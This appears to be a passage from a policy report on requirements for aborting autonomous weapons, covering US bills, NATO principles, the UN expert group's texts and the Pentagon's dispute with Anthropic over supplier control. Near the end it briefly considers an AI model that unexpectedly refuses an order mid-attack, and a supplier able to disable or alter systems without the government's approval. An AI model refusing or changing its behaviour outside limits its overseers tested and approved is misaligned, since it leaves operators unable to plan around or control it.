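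A directive is easy to change, as the June order shows, and an act of Congress would be more durable. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate committee had approved rules in this area. To become law, a committee's text must pass both chambers, which negotiate a final version, and then go to the president to sign or veto.

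The exact wording of such a law would matter greatly. A bill from Senator Mark Kelly contains the qualifier "when appropriate given system design". A law that required weapons to have an abort function only under that condition could sensibly exempt a missile that hits its target three seconds after the first sign of trouble. But a manufacturer could leave out the radio to save money and then argue that an abort function was not appropriate for the design.

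A tighter exemption would depend on circumstances that the manufacturer does not control. For example, the law could exempt a weapon if its flight was too short for an operator to respond, or if it operated where there were no civilians. A weapon that searched for targets for hours would then need either a link or automatic limits that officials had tested.

### NATO and the United Nations

NATO's 2021 principles for responsible military AI include governability. The wording closely follows the American principle, except that it gives disengagement and deactivation as examples of the steps members should be able to take when a system behaves in unintended ways. An ally could therefore argue that switching to a slower mode, or warning nearby troops, was enough.

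The principles also call for clear human responsibility, but they do not specify who may abort when one country owns the aircraft, a second provides the operator and a third commands the mission. Allies would have to agree on that beforehand, as they would on the meaning of "hold fire".

The main international negotiations on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states. A group of governmental experts (GGE) has worked on a possible agreement. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an unfinished draft, dealt with aborts more directly than the American directive. It said that states should ensure these weapons can be deactivated in a timely manner "and/or" have a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves.

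Because of the "and/or", a drone without a radio would comply if it had a timer that made it safe after an hour. The timer would limit how long the drone could do harm but would not protect a bus that arrived after ten minutes. The draft also used "should", which is weaker than the "must" it used for some other duties.

Other parts of the draft were stricter. It prohibited the use of a system whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. For a weapon that nobody can recall, this probably matters more than the line about deactivation, because the user has to show before launch that the effects will stay within limits. The draft also said that a system should not be able to significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, which resembles TNO's rule that a system must never change its own goal function.

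The draft said that people and states remain accountable for their decisions because accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". It asked states for training, understandable displays, and effective ways to investigate incidents that may have been unlawful. It did not say whether an operator should be held accountable for stopping an attack.

The experts agreed on a final version in early September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described it as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The final version differs from the December draft, so the clause on deactivation may have been changed or removed. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had made last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had been deleted, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of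 the High Contracting Parties*). The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, nevertheless called the result monumental, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

The central phrase changed from "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in the December draft to "control and human judgment" in the final text. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

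Another United Nations transcript shows that Turkey interpreted the phrase more narrowly, saying that it creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. That is reasonable, since an operator does not have to steer an aircraft to be able to stop it. But a state could accept Turkey's reading and still field a weapon with no link to an operator. Russia went further at the preparatory meeting and said that each state should choose its own forms and methods of human control.

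The treaty's members met in November to decide what to do with the text. They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, because decisions need consensus and the United States and Russia were among the states opposed, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The experts will instead draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

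The Swiss president of the conference defended the outcome as significant progress, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The outcome changes nothing for an operator in 2026. Existing law still requires some attacks to be cancelled, but no global treaty specifically requires an autonomous weapon to have the equipment to cancel them.

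### Suppliers with a switch of their own

A company that makes a weapon's software may also be able to stop the weapon by withdrawing access to a model that runs on the company's servers, sending an update that changes the system's behaviour, or training the model to refuse certain tasks. The June memorandum requires the government to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that troops depend on without federal knowledge and approval.

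Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but can grant exceptions of up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz note that many people see this as a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude.

According to the Arms Control Association, Hegseth instructed the department on 9 January to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance in the United States. In February and March, the Pentagon took what the association calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that may endanger military systems.

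Courts have since ruled differently on two versions of the designation, which rested on different laws. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an article from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

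The dispute began over contract terms, not over a supplier halting a weapon during a mission. But the argument the court accepted clearly affects aborts, because a supplier that can stop a system for good reasons can also stop it for bad ones.

Suppose the maker of the 40-site aircraft's recognition software discovers that its latest update labels some lorries as radar vehicles. Twenty aircraft are in the air, each makes two attacks an hour, and one attack in 20 hits a lorry. If the company could disable the software at once, it would save about two lorries for every hour it would otherwise take to reach the right commander.

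The same switch could stop 20 aircraft in the middle of a battle. An enemy who broke into the company's network could use it, and so could an employee who opposed the war. The company would not know where each aircraft was or what the troops were facing, and an aircraft that suddenly lost its software might crash. The government has good reason not to want such a switch to exist without its knowledge.

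A supplier can limit a weapon without sabotaging it. A rule that blocks attacks outside a permitted area also prevents some uses of the weapon, and the directive requires similar safeguards. The important difference is whether the military knew about, tested and approved the limit before the mission. A model that unexpectedly refused an order during an attack would be hard to plan around, even if the refusal was justified.

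For the lorry fault, it is safer to leave the switch with the commander and give the company a duty to warn. The company would need a contact who answers at any hour, and the commander would need a way to recall every aircraft with the faulty update. The memorandum allows such warnings because it restricts disabling and changing systems, not reporting faults. The company would also need data from real missions to find such faults, particularly if, as in the TNO framework, a court could later ask it to show that the system worked properly.
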